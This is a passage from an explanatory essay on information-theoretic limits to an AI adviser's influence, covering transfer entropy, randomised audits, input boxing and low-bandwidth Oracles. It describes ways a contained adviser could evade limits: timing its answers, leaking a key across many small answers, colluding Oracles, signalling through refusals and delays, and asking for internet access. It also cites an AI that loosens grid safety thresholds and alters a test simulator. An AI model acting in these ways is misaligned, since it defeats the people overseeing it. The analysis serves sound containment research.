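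Tipping the market requires a large enough push at a suitable time. If the first service had only 30% of the market, a one-point subsidy would not save it. An adviser that can watch the market could wait until the services were level. The limit on its answers does not restrict how much it watches. If it says "no preference" in 39 quarters out of 40 and names a service in the remaining one, its choice of quarter conveys at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits over the ten years.

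The limit on holding also disappears if the ministry obtains its own usage figures. The adviser can then send one fixed rule: "each quarter, measure the lead and apply a correction of twice its size in the other direction". The ministry can hold the market level from then on without further advice. The data-rate theorem still requires information to flow from the market to the subsidy, but none of it passes through the adviser. The effect is part of the blind term, as it was for the households that checked their own ovens.

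### From L bits to nL

If each answer has at most L bits, n answers at fixed times have at most nL bits between them:

Σ I(Xₜ;Aₜ|past) ≤ H(A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ nL

The limit on how far the adviser's goal can determine the outcome also becomes nL. This holds even though what the adviser observes later may depend on its earlier answers, and therefore on its goal. Suppose someone sees every observation and every answer in order. Given what they have already seen, they learn nothing more about the goal from the next observation and at most L bits from the next answer. After n answers they have learned at most nL bits about the goal, and someone who sees only the final outcome can't learn more.

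A limit that looks strict for one answer can soon become loose when answers repeat. Five bits a day is 1,825 bits in a year. An adviser limited to ten bits a week can reveal a 128-bit encryption key in 13 weeks. Three ten-bit answers allow 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. The earlier bound on a chosen event then no longer rules out certainty, even if random answers would cause the event only once in a billion times.

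A limit on the total number of bits would restrict an adviser's ability to hold a system in place much more than a limit on the bits in each answer would. Suppose the adviser in the messaging market starts with a range of 8 points and has 20 bits in total. Even without disturbances, the range after n quarters is at least 8 × 2ⁿ/2²⁰ points. After 24 quarters, that is 128 points, which is more than the whole market. But the same adviser could tip the market with just its first bit.

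## Estimating influence from records with transfer entropy

An institution that has used an adviser for a year usually has a log of the adviser's answers and what staff did next. It rarely knows how staff would have responded to answers they never received, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound and the empowerment calculation both require that information. Transfer entropy is a popular way to estimate influence from the log alone.

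Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted a measure of information exchange that has a direction. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it includes whatever two series share because of a common history. Transfer entropy measures how much one series' past improves the prediction of another, beyond what that other's own past already allows. If Uₜ is the reader's action on day t and Aₜ is the adviser's answer that evening, then

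T(A→U) = I(Uₜ₊₁; answers up to t | actions up to t)

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) writes the simplest version, with a history of one day, as the difference between two conditional entropies:

T(A→U) = H(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ) − H(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ,Aₜ)

The bound that Leighton and colleagues proved for continuing control also uses a transfer entropy rate, but from the system to the control actions.

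### Eight evenings of advice

Suppose an adviser says "buy" (1) or "wait" (0) every evening, and the reader acts the next day.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer that evening | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

The reader repeats the previous day's action in three cases out of four, whether that action was to buy or to wait. Someone who knows only the previous action therefore has h(1/4) = 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the next one.

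The answers reduce this uncertainty. On four evenings the adviser recommended repeating that day's action, and the reader always did, which leaves 0 bits. On the other four evenings the adviser recommended a change, and the reader made it twice, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so

T(A→U) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits per day

This treats the proportions in the table as if they were the true probabilities, which eight days can't establish.

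### Granger causality and directed information

Economists have used a related measure, Granger causality, since 1969. It compares a linear forecast of the reader's next action based only on past actions with one that also uses past answers. It is usually calculated as the natural logarithm of the first forecast's error variance divided by the second's. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that, for normally distributed variables, this is twice the transfer entropy in nats. If the answers halve the error variance, for example, the transfer entropy is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

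An analyst whose data are roughly normally distributed, such as daily spending, can estimate transfer entropy by ordinary regression. The estimate does not by itself prove causation, however. Barnett and colleagues point out that the only way to identify a system's physical causes unambiguously is to disturb the system and observe the consequences.

In a conversation, the adviser's answers affect what the user writes next, and what the user writes affects the next answer. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, suits this case. According to *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), Massey had noticed that the standard definition of a memoryless channel ruled out feedback from the receiver to the sender. For n rounds in which the adviser speaks first, directed information is

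I(A→U) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Uₜ | U₁, …, Uₜ₋₁)

Each term of directed information includes the answer from the same round, whereas transfer entropy uses only earlier answers. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of directed information to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s modelled dialogue as two random processes and used his measures to analyse how two monkeys interacted. The paper also presents Massey's conservation law, under which the mutual information between the two sides of a conversation equals the sum of the flows in the two directions.

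Suppose a user types a random "yes" or "no" in each of ten rounds, and the adviser starts every round after the first by repeating the user's word from the previous round. The two sides share 9 bits, all flowing from user to adviser. If the adviser instead chooses its words at random and the user repeats each one, they share 10 bits, all flowing from adviser to user.

The flow from user to adviser also shows how misleading a log can be. Tsur and colleagues show that, if no outside factor affects both sides, this flow equals the average divergence between the distribution of the user's words given the answers in the log and their distribution if somebody had imposed those same answers. When the adviser merely repeats the user, the divergence is 9 bits, because nine of the user's words can be predicted perfectly from the logged answers, but imposing different answers would not have changed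 any of them.

### A common cause outside the log

Directed information and transfer entropy both fail as measures of influence when something outside the log affects both parties. Suppose an adviser posts "sell" or "hold" every evening according to a price report, which is equally likely to point either way. A farmer who has never heard of the adviser receives the same report the next morning and acts on it. The farmer's past actions don't help predict the next one, but the adviser's answer predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy from the adviser to the farmer is therefore 1 bit per day, even though the adviser has no influence on the farmer.

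Schreiber compared the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea and found a stronger flow of information from heart to breath than from breath to heart. He added that both could instead be responding to a common external trigger.

If the log includes the price report, the analyst can condition on it as well, and the transfer entropy then falls to zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that without such conditioning, transfer entropy produced many false links in networks where influence spreads from one source along several branches. But an adviser and its readers learn about the same world from countless sources, so few logs contain all the information they have in common. Schreiber also warns that conditioning on many variables creates immense numerical problems.

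### An adviser that repeats the reader's plan

Transfer entropy can also miss influence. Suppose each user records a plan before consulting an adviser that always endorses it. The users always go ahead, but any of them would have dropped the plan if the adviser had objected. Their log is the same as it would be if they had ignored the adviser. The recorded plan already predicts the action, so the adviser's answer adds nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy is zero.

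Occasional disagreement raises the transfer entropy only a little. If the adviser contradicts the plan in one case in 100 and the user always obeys, the transfer entropy is h(0.01) = 0.08 bits per decision, although the adviser could have reversed any of the decisions.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which transfer entropy is zero whether or not two devices influence each other. Each device shows 0 or 1. They start with opposite digits and swap them at every step, either because each copies the other or because each reverses its own digit independently. The records are identical in both cases. An experimenter who set one device at random would see the other copy it in the first case, an information flow of 1 bit, but not in the second.

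Transfer entropy can also understate influence in less artificial systems. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) studied a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change according to their own state and their two neighbours' states. With one well-known rule, the average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, while the information flow under intervention was 0.523 bits. Much of the row repeats a regular pattern, so a cell's past predicts its future even though a change in its neighbour would alter that future.

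For linear systems, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculate exactly how much influence these measures miss. With one source and one receiver, Granger causality understates the receiver's true response by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two. If an adviser's answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the reader's current position, Granger causality misses 81% of the response. A response that would give 0.5 bits of transfer entropy without this correlation then gives only 0.13 bits.

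Cattafesta and colleagues applied the same analysis to brain scans of ten people at rest, divided into 80 regions. Granger causality between groups of regions was on average 39.4% lower than the response in the fitted model. When they also conditioned on all the other regions, the shortfall rose to 73.0%. Conditioning on more variables is the standard way to avoid mistaking a common cause for influence, but it risks hiding more of the real influence.

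### When two sources share one bit

Transfer entropy is also hard to interpret when an outcome depends on a combination of causes. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses an example that matches the coin on the table, with a random instruction every day. The transfer entropy from the instructions to the coin is 1 bit per day. But predicting which side will show requires both the instruction and the coin's previous side, so crediting the whole bit to the adviser is arbitrary. One could equally condition on the instructions first and credit the bit to the coin's past.

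Transfer entropy to the reader can be zero for each of two advisers who together determine every action. This happens if each adviser sends a random binary digit every day and the reader acts the next day only when the digits differ. If the analyst conditions on the other adviser's digits, each adviser's transfer entropy rises to 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits of influence over a one-bit decision. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a variable removes information that the two sources duplicate but adds information that exists only in their combination.

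This matters less for limiting an adviser than the other two failures do. An auditor who wants to know whether the answers affected the coin can accept the conditional figure of 1 bit without deciding who gets credit for it. The case of two advisers is more serious, because auditing them separately would miss their joint effect. Treating their answers as one combined answer gives the correct total of 1 bit.

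### Randomising the answers

As in the definition of empowerment, the remedy is to set the answers independently of everything else. Ay and Polani compare this to pouring dye into a river to trace where the water goes. Their information flow is the mutual information between answer and outcome under such an intervention:

I = Σ p(a) p(u|do a) log₂ [ p(u|do a) / p(u) ]

Here p(u|do a) is the probability of action u when the experimenter imposes answer a, and p(u) is the average of these probabilities over the answers. If fair coin tosses set the answers, the result is 0 bits for the farmer who never reads the posts and 1 bit for the users who would have obeyed an objection.

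Ay and Polani also allow the experimenter to hold background variables fixed, such as the user's plan. According to *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), p(a) is then the distribution the source would have with that background held fixed. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues object in *Quantifying causal influences* (2013) that this can bring the original problem back. An adviser that always endorses the plan has only one possible answer once the plan is fixed, so the flow is zero again.

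Janzing and colleagues instead draw each input at random from its overall frequencies. Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that works less well for them. To measure its effect, they would hand out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. For an adviser, this means giving each user an answer written for somebody else.

A practical experiment on a yes-or-no adviser could run as follows.

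1. Before giving any answer, record the reader's plan and the circumstances that would normally affect the advice.
2. Choose at random between "go ahead", "wait" and no answer at all.
3. Record an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether the reader has signed the contract within 30 days.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the two answers and the outcome, separately for each recorded plan.

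Suppose 300 readers with the same plan take part, 100 in each group. After "go ahead" 80 of them sign, after "wait" 40 do, and with no answer 70 do. The two answers carry

h(0.6) − ½[h(0.8) + h(0.4)] = 0.12 bits

about the outcome. The control group, which receives no answer, shows that "go ahead" persuades few people who wouldn't have signed anyway, while "wait" stops 30 in 100. Mutual information doesn't reveal this, because the figure would still be 0.12 bits if only 40 unadvised readers had signed.

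Recording the circumstances first is necessary because random answers can have an effect that shows only when the starting state is known, as with the coin on the table. The outcome should also be something that matters, because a reader may click "accept" and then do nothing, or ignore the advice at first and follow it a month later.

For a whole conversation, the experimenter has to randomise the answer in every round. The user's earlier words then don't affect the answers, so directed information measures the effect of the answers and not just their value for prediction.

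Such an experiment can show little about cases with an obvious right answer, because an institution can decently randomise only where either answer would be reasonable. Readers may also stop trusting an adviser whose answers have become erratic. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the more general worry that intervening disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed one. Randomising a small share of the answers reduces the disturbance but requires more cases.

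When nobody can intervene, Lizier and Prokopenko suggest what statisticians call back-door adjustment. If the log contains variables S that account for every common cause of answer and action, and the answer doesn't affect those variables, then

p(u|do a) = Σ p(u|a,s) p(s)

Estimating an adviser's influence from records requires that the adviser sometimes gives each possible answer in each circumstance. If it always endorses the plan, the log contains no objections, so no analysis of it can determine what effect an objection would have had.

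### Bits that come from chance

In a small sample, even random answers appear to carry information about unrelated actions. Suppose an adviser gives one of ten answers and a reader independently takes one of ten actions. An analyst sorts 100 independent observations into a ten-by-ten table and uses the observed proportions as probabilities. By chance, some cells contain two or three observations and many contain none, so the answers and actions seem related.

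Tsur and colleagues describe the distribution of this kind of estimate when the true value is zero. Multiplied by twice the number of observations, the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is its number of degrees of freedom. A ten-by-ten table has 9 × 9 = 81 degrees of freedom, so the expected estimate is

81 / (2 × 100) = 0.405 nats = 0.58 bits

That is more than half a bit of estimated influence when the true influence is zero. The approximation is rough when cells average one observation each. If all answers and all actions are equally likely, the exact expectation is about 0.69 bits.

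The false information in an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Estimating transfer entropy takes more data than estimating mutual information because the analyst has to fill a separate table for each previous action.

| What the analyst estimates | Degrees of freedom | Observations needed to bring chance below 0.01 bits, about |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer and action | 1 | 70 |
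| Ten answers and ten actions | 81 | 5,800 |
| The same, given the previous action | 810 | 58,000 |
| The same, given the previous two actions | 8,100 | 580,000 |
| 1,024 answers and 1,024 actions | 1,046,529 | 75 million |

An analyst can subtract the expected chance value, but for the 100 observations above, the estimate would still be about 0.11 bits too high. It is usually safer to shuffle the answers among cases at random many times, recalculate the estimate each time and subtract the average from the original estimate. For transfer entropy, the analyst should shuffle answers only among cases with the same past actions. The spread of the shuffled results can also be used to test whether the original estimate is larger than chance would usually produce. With 1,000 observations in the ten-by-ten table, chance produces 0.058 bits on average and more than 0.074 bits about one time in 20.

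The eight evenings of advice fail this test. If we shuffle the four answers that followed days of waiting among themselves, and do the same with the four that followed days of buying, every arrangement gives 0.311 bits. The log therefore contains no evidence that the reader paid attention to the adviser.

A larger sample doesn't solve every problem. Cattafesta and colleagues used ten million time steps and a shuffle correction in a simulated system, but their estimates still differed from theory when successive values were almost identical. Other estimation methods can err in the opposite direction. Schreiber's method, which averages over nearby data points, gave estimates that fell towards zero at fine resolution because there were too few neighbours. Even without bias, when the influence is real, random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes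 four times as many observations. Those observations also have to be independent, and 100 messages from one user may provide little more information than a few would.

The most effective way to reduce the number of cases needed is to use fewer categories. A study that sorts answers into "for" and "against" needs hundreds of cases instead of thousands, but it misses any influence that depends on finer differences.

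### Measurements in language

Free text can't be tabulated usefully, because almost every answer is unique. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses large language models to supply the probabilities instead. Its semantic transfer entropy measures how much one speaker's words help to predict the content of another's. A companion measure separates what several sources contribute individually, what they duplicate, and what they provide only in combination. James and colleagues found that transfer entropy doesn't make this distinction.

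They report four experiments. Less information flowed in dialogue with cognitively rigid speakers. In persuasive conversations, the persuader had the most influence on what was said. The direction of flow between therapist and client distinguished good psychotherapy from poor. In argumentative essays, premises contributed jointly to what followed.

Such a measure could show whether the adviser or the user leads a conversation. However, it tracks words, and a user can adopt an adviser's vocabulary without changing a decision. It also measures how much one speaker's words help predict the other's, so it can be high when both are reacting to the same event, and low when an adviser echoes a user who would have backed down if challenged.

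*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) uses directed information in a theory of how language models generate text, where it measures the flow of information between parts of a token sequence. This could help explain how a prompt shapes an answer, but the calculation doesn't include the reader's action.

### Past influence is not a ceiling

All these figures estimate how much influence an adviser has had, but they don't give an upper bound on how much it could have later. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the "factual" influence of one variable on another, and channel capacity the "potential" influence. For an adviser, this capacity is its empowerment. They prefer the factual measure because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, which makes it hard to estimate from sparse data. But those inputs are the ones that concern someone who fears an adviser will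 start to behave differently.

Suppose an adviser contradicts its users' plans once in 10,000 decisions, and the users always obey. The true transfer entropy is 0.0015 bits per decision. A log of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no contradictions, in which case the estimated transfer entropy is zero. The adviser's empowerment over each decision is still 1 bit, and it could exert that influence in its next answer.

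A randomised experiment would reveal this bit, but it measures influence only among the answers it includes. If it tests two answers, the result can't exceed 1 bit, even if the adviser can recommend any of 1,024 options and the reader would follow any of them.

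## Restricting an adviser's inputs or outputs

Designers who don't trust an adviser can withhold information from it or restrict the answers it may give. Withholding information is less familiar, because most proposals for containing an AI focus on its outputs.

### Limiting what the adviser knows

In 2023 Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, proposed containing an AI by limiting its information about the outside world. They call this input boxing. They assume an AI that draws every valid conclusion from its data, so that more intelligence would not help it. Its information then depends only on what it started with, what it has received and what it has used:

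information now = initial information + information received − information used up

Bringing about any particular outcome takes some minimum amount of information. An AI is input-boxed if it has less information than the easiest way of escaping requires.

Shovelain and McKernon rely on Touchette and Lloyd's limit, under which each bit of information about a system's state lets a controller reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without any information. This doesn't imply that an adviser needs some minimum amount of information to have a large effect, because the limit also allows for whatever the adviser can achieve without information about the state, such as emptying a town with one broadcast. Subtracting information once it has been used is also doubtful, because some information can be reused. Information about a gas molecule's position becomes useless once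 a controller has moved the molecule, but a password that worked today usually works tomorrow.

Let k be the number of bits in everything an adviser has ever received, including its training data, and let b be the probability of a chosen event under the best blind policy. By the earlier bound, the adviser can't raise that probability above 2ᵏ × b, so it needs at least log₂(1/b) bits to make the event certain.

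This minimum depends on the form of the answer. Suppose an adviser knows no English and has to type "leave" to empty the town. As far as it knows, any of 26⁵ = 11.9 million five-letter strings could be the order, so it needs 23.5 bits of information to pick the right one. If its designers instead provide two buttons, one of which sends the order, it needs only 1 bit. A short list of ready-made answers therefore makes it easier for an ignorant adviser to have a large effect.

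*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) outlines how to build an adviser with little knowledge. An existing AI would produce the smallest system that can still learn. This system would omit vocabulary, history and other facts that nobody can work out from first principles. Its designers would then teach it one narrow subject, such as aircraft design, and keep track of the information they gave it. After each task, they could restore a saved copy so that the system would not accumulate information.

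Drexler concedes that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. Shovelain and McKernon similarly warn that nearby voices or magnetic fields might slightly change the image from a low-resolution camera.

Another suggestion is to delay information instead of withholding it. If a coin has an 11% chance of being turned over each night, a report of which side is up provides 0.5 bits about the current side after one night, 0.29 after two and 0.02 after a week. A delay would hinder an adviser that wanted to exploit share prices, but it wouldn't make a password less useful if nobody changes it.

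### The reply to the password example

Shovelain and McKernon defend input boxing against Wentworth's counterexample, in which 50 observed bits unlock a million bits of control. They argue that a password is useful only because it lets the AI gather or unlock further information, and that the immediate value of any piece of information can't exceed the information it contains plus what the AI already knew. An AI that can't use a password to get further information would therefore gain little from it.

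But in Wentworth's example the adviser sends the password and a million-bit message in a single answer, so it needs no further observations. The message expresses the adviser's goal and could consist of random digits or the digits of π, which contain no information about the world. One could defend the reply by counting the goal as prior knowledge, but withholding facts about the world would not limit that knowledge. And in the earlier variant where the password alone clears the file, the adviser needs only the 50 bits.

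Withholding the password itself works, because an adviser with a billion bits of information about other matters and none about the password still has only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of opening the lock with one guess. Shovelain and McKernon consider withholding only hazardous information, which they expect to be more practical than limiting all information, though without the same guarantee. For a particular lock, the guarantee is as strong as before, but it doesn't cover routes that the designers have overlooked.

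### Models that already know a great deal

A trained language model starts with a lot of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number that training adjusts). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) derives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies.

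A model with 6.9 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, so a person would need 79 years to process that much. Most of this knowledge is irrelevant to any particular harm, but 30 relevant bits are enough to make a one-in-a-billion event certain. A limit on the total number of bits would therefore have to be far too low for the model to be useful.

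Developers can still choose which knowledge to leave out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about these topics but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject.

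The filtered models were trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the unfiltered one, because O'Brien and colleagues reused some of the remaining documents. The result therefore came from removing particular content rather than from training on fewer tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in their context, for example by a search tool. No defence they tested withstood a combination of such retrieval and further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, also notes that external tools can return information that developers kept out of training. A restriction on an adviser's inputs therefore has to cover its readers' questions and attachments as well as its training data.

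### Information in the service of a flawed goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine how an AI's knowledge affects the harm it does when its designers can't state exactly what they want. The AI knows which policies lead to which outcomes and chooses the policy that best serves a goal G that approximates what they want. In one example, an AI maintains software for an electricity grid and aims to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

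An AI that knew nothing about the grid or its designers' wishes would be unlikely to achieve either change. Marklund and colleagues call such an AI's performance "useless but benign". They expect much worse results from an AI that knows its environment well and pursues an arbitrary goal, because it might rearrange the world to suit that goal. They define a catastrophe as an average value below some threshold v between these two levels.

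If R stands for what the designers really want, avoiding catastrophe requires the goal to contain at least this much information about R:

I(R;G) ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability with which a fully informed AI could attain any single outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the divergence of a coin with probability v of heads from a coin with probability w, where w is close to the value that an arbitrary goal would achieve. Roughly, D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The designers need about 1/p safe outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

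Marklund and colleagues conclude that the designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their conclusion depends on figures nobody has measured. If, for example, v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is 3.98 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

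The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In an extension, outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of attaining some outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues expect p to remain tiny, because they think similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If people instead judge outcomes by a few broad features, such as whether anyone died, a capable AI could usually attain an outcome in any group, and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

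Another theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that optimises its goal G only weakly. The AI starts from a base policy that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, then multiplies the probability of each by e^(λ × score), where the score measures how well the policy serves G. For any amount of information about the designers' wishes, however small, there is a goal containing that much information and a λ above zero that together give a better average result than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the policies in the base sometimes differ in true value.

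An invented example shows why the strength matters. An adviser chooses among a very large number of plans. Half score 1 and are really worth 1, while nearly all the others score 0 and are worth 0. One plan in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 10 but is worth −1.

| Strength λ | Average value | Divergence from the base policy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
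| 1.5 | −0.17 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.98 | 19.7 |

Increasing λ from 1 to 1.5 turns an improvement into a loss. Under Goldilocks' Law, a beneficial strength exists, but the law doesn't provide a way to find it. In the table, the right choice depends on how common the flawed plans are and how highly they score, which the designers wouldn't know. The proof also uses a convenient goal, the designers' true wishes plus independent random noise, whereas a real flaw may systematically favour harmful plans.

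Marklund and colleagues interpret two common practices, keeping a trained model close to a base policy and stopping its training early, as limits on what the AI learns about its environment. They acknowledge that these limits also reduce the value the AI can produce. They don't give a formula for how harm grows with each bit the AI learns.

An uninformed adviser is also less clearly harmless. In their examples, ignorance is harmless because random actions rarely achieve anything. An untrained robot falls over, and a random programming agent can't produce a change that anyone accepts. But if a town obeys whichever of two broadcasts the adviser selects, even a random choice moves a million people.

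### A list of acceptable answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would lead to the Oracle's escape and that an unrestricted Oracle would find and give it. They therefore restrict the low-bandwidth Oracle to a checked list of answers.

Let h(x,a) be the expected harm if the adviser gives answer a when the world is in state x. Whatever the adviser knows or wants,

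expected harm ≤ the largest h(x,a) for any state x and any listed answer a

The number of answers doesn't appear in this bound. Choosing from a list of 1,000 harmless doses of a drug conveys about ten bits, but that list is safer than a list of two doses, one of them lethal. A short list helps because somebody has to check every entry. The checker also has to consider each answer in the state where it would do the most harm, since a hostile adviser could wait for that state.

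Longer lists are more useful, but the benefit grows slowly. Suppose an honest adviser picks the best of several proposals whose quality is normally distributed, and checking one proposal takes ten minutes.

| Bits | Proposals | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above average | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 171 hours |
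| 20 | about 1 million | 4.9 | 175,000 hours |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 6.1 | 179 million hours |

Going from ten bits to twenty improves the expected choice by about half but takes 1,024 times as much checking. Twenty bits requires checking about 1.05 million proposals, which would take one person 87 years at about ten minutes per proposal and 2,000 working hours a year.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the adviser's reward to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the present answer and on events before a fixed date. Otherwise the adviser could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. This condition restrains the adviser only if it actually pursues the reward, whereas the list limits it whatever its goal.

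The other condition is that publishing the answer should not change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions top answer preserving. For example, an adviser might be asked to name the share that will rise most this week, when three shares are on course to rise by 5%, 4% and 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point to a share's rise, only the first share is a correct answer. If it adds two points, the second share would also be correct, because it would rise by 6% if named. The adviser could then choose which of the two rises most.

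The funding agency's question has no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project alongside one picked at random, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice performs. In *Contest*, a 2019 competition for good questions to ask Oracles, Armstrong applied this method to a choice among a million AI safety projects, with the results judged after a year. The agency would have to fund a second project and wait a year for the result.

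A commenter on the competition described how the reward could still lead the adviser to give bad advice. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge and one listed action would stop it. The adviser might recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then take over and give the adviser the maximum reward. A checker who considers only each answer's direct effects could miss this, since the harm comes from leaving the hostile AI unopposed.

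### Combining restricted advisers

Two lists of answers can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together, as in the earlier case of two five-bit Oracles. A checker who approves the lists separately examines 64 answers, but the reader may receive any of 1,024 pairs. With three Oracles, the checker examines 96 answers, and the reader may receive any of 32,768 combinations.

If one adviser chooses a patient's heart drug and another chooses an antibiotic, each drug may be safe on its own but harmful with the other. Checking each adviser's choice separately can't reveal this. Drexler raises the same concern about narrow systems, which can be safe individually but risky in combination.

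Armstrong and O'Rourke permit such combinations when someone can verify and reward the first Oracle's answer before running the second. If the two answers make sense only together, each Oracle can contribute part of a dangerous message and both can benefit from escape. Rewarding the first answer separately removes the incentive to cooperate, but only for Oracles that pursue their episodic rewards. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the Oracles' goals requires checking all 1,024 pairs.

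### Silence, timing and refusals

A count of the adviser's permitted answers has to include everything a reader can notice about its behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the list of answers to include a blank one, but delays and refusals can also carry information.

| What the reader can notice | Possible signals | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" or one of five differently worded refusals | 7 | 2.8 |
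| "Yes" or "no" with a confidence from 0% to 100% | 202 | 7.7 |
| "Yes" or "no" at any second within an hour, or silence | 7,201 | 12.8 |

Designers can remove most of these extra signals by releasing every answer at a fixed time and replacing all refusals, errors and delays with the same blank. The checker then has to examine what readers would do after a blank, because an adviser can cause harm by staying silent when people are relying on a warning.

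*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a stricter arrangement for mathematical questions. The AI submits a proof to a simple program, which reports only whether the proof is correct and then destroys it. If the program works, the AI can't make a false theorem appear proved. But if no correct proof arrives, the reader can't tell whether the theorem is false or the AI failed to prove it, perhaps deliberately. The AI therefore has one bit of control when it can prove the theorem and none when the theorem is false.

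The same method works for any question whose positive answers have a certificate that a computer can check quickly. It would help the funding agency much less, because no short certificate shows that a research project will succeed.

Free text is at the other extreme. A 500-token answer can carry 8,300 bits, about 277 times the 30 bits at which the counting bound stops limiting an event with a one-in-a-billion baseline probability. To guarantee by counting alone that such an answer can't raise an event's probability above one in a million, somebody would have to show that random text would cause the event with a probability below about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁶, which no test could establish.

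Fixed templates are a compromise. With 1,024 proposals and 100 possible amounts, the template "Fund proposal ___ with £___ thousand" allows 102,400 different answers, or 16.6 bits, as much as a single token of free text. A checker can't read every possible answer but can examine the proposals and set a maximum payment.

### Short messages that start long processes

An adviser limited to a few bits a day may seem unable to accomplish much. A 2025 post by the LessWrong user benwr, *biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s*, applies similar reasoning to humanity. An agent that makes one binary choice per second can at best halve the set of possible worlds each second. The highest estimates of human throughput are around 50 bits per second, so eight billion people would have at most 400 billion bits per second of control over the world.

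Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied with a thought experiment in which someone has written a program for a superintelligence that will do whatever the person who presses its "go" button would most want. Pressing the button is a single binary choice, but it starts a process that can keep improving the world by that person's standards. benwr then accepted that the argument about halving was not quite right.

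The earlier limit of L bits on choice applies only if the adviser's goal affects the outcome solely through its answer. The button falls outside that limit because Soares's machine works out what the person wants by itself, which lets the person's preferences determine far more than one bit of the future. An adviser could get around the limit in a similar way by answering "yes" when asked whether to connect it to the internet, since its goal could then affect the world through its later actions online.

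Another commenter doubted that 400 gigabits per second is small, since it allows a choice every second among 2^(400 billion) possibilities, a number with about 120 billion digits. With Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, the total would be 80 gigabits per second, which still allows a choice among an immense number of possibilities. Neither total measures how much each choice matters.

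A short message can start only processes that its readers and the world have already made possible. An adviser limited to ten bits can't send a new genetic sequence of 4,000 letters, which would take up to 8,000 bits, but it can select one from a catalogue of 1,024. The people who check the list therefore have to consider where each choice could eventually lead. The funding agency, for example, has to ask what a laboratory might do with its money over many years, as well as whether the grant itself is acceptable. Ten minutes per proposal is probably far too little time for that.

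### What the restrictions cost

Readers lose a lot when an adviser can only choose from a list. As Armstrong notes in *Contest*, they can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. The adviser can't explain its choice, point out that the question is bad, or propose something nobody has thought of.

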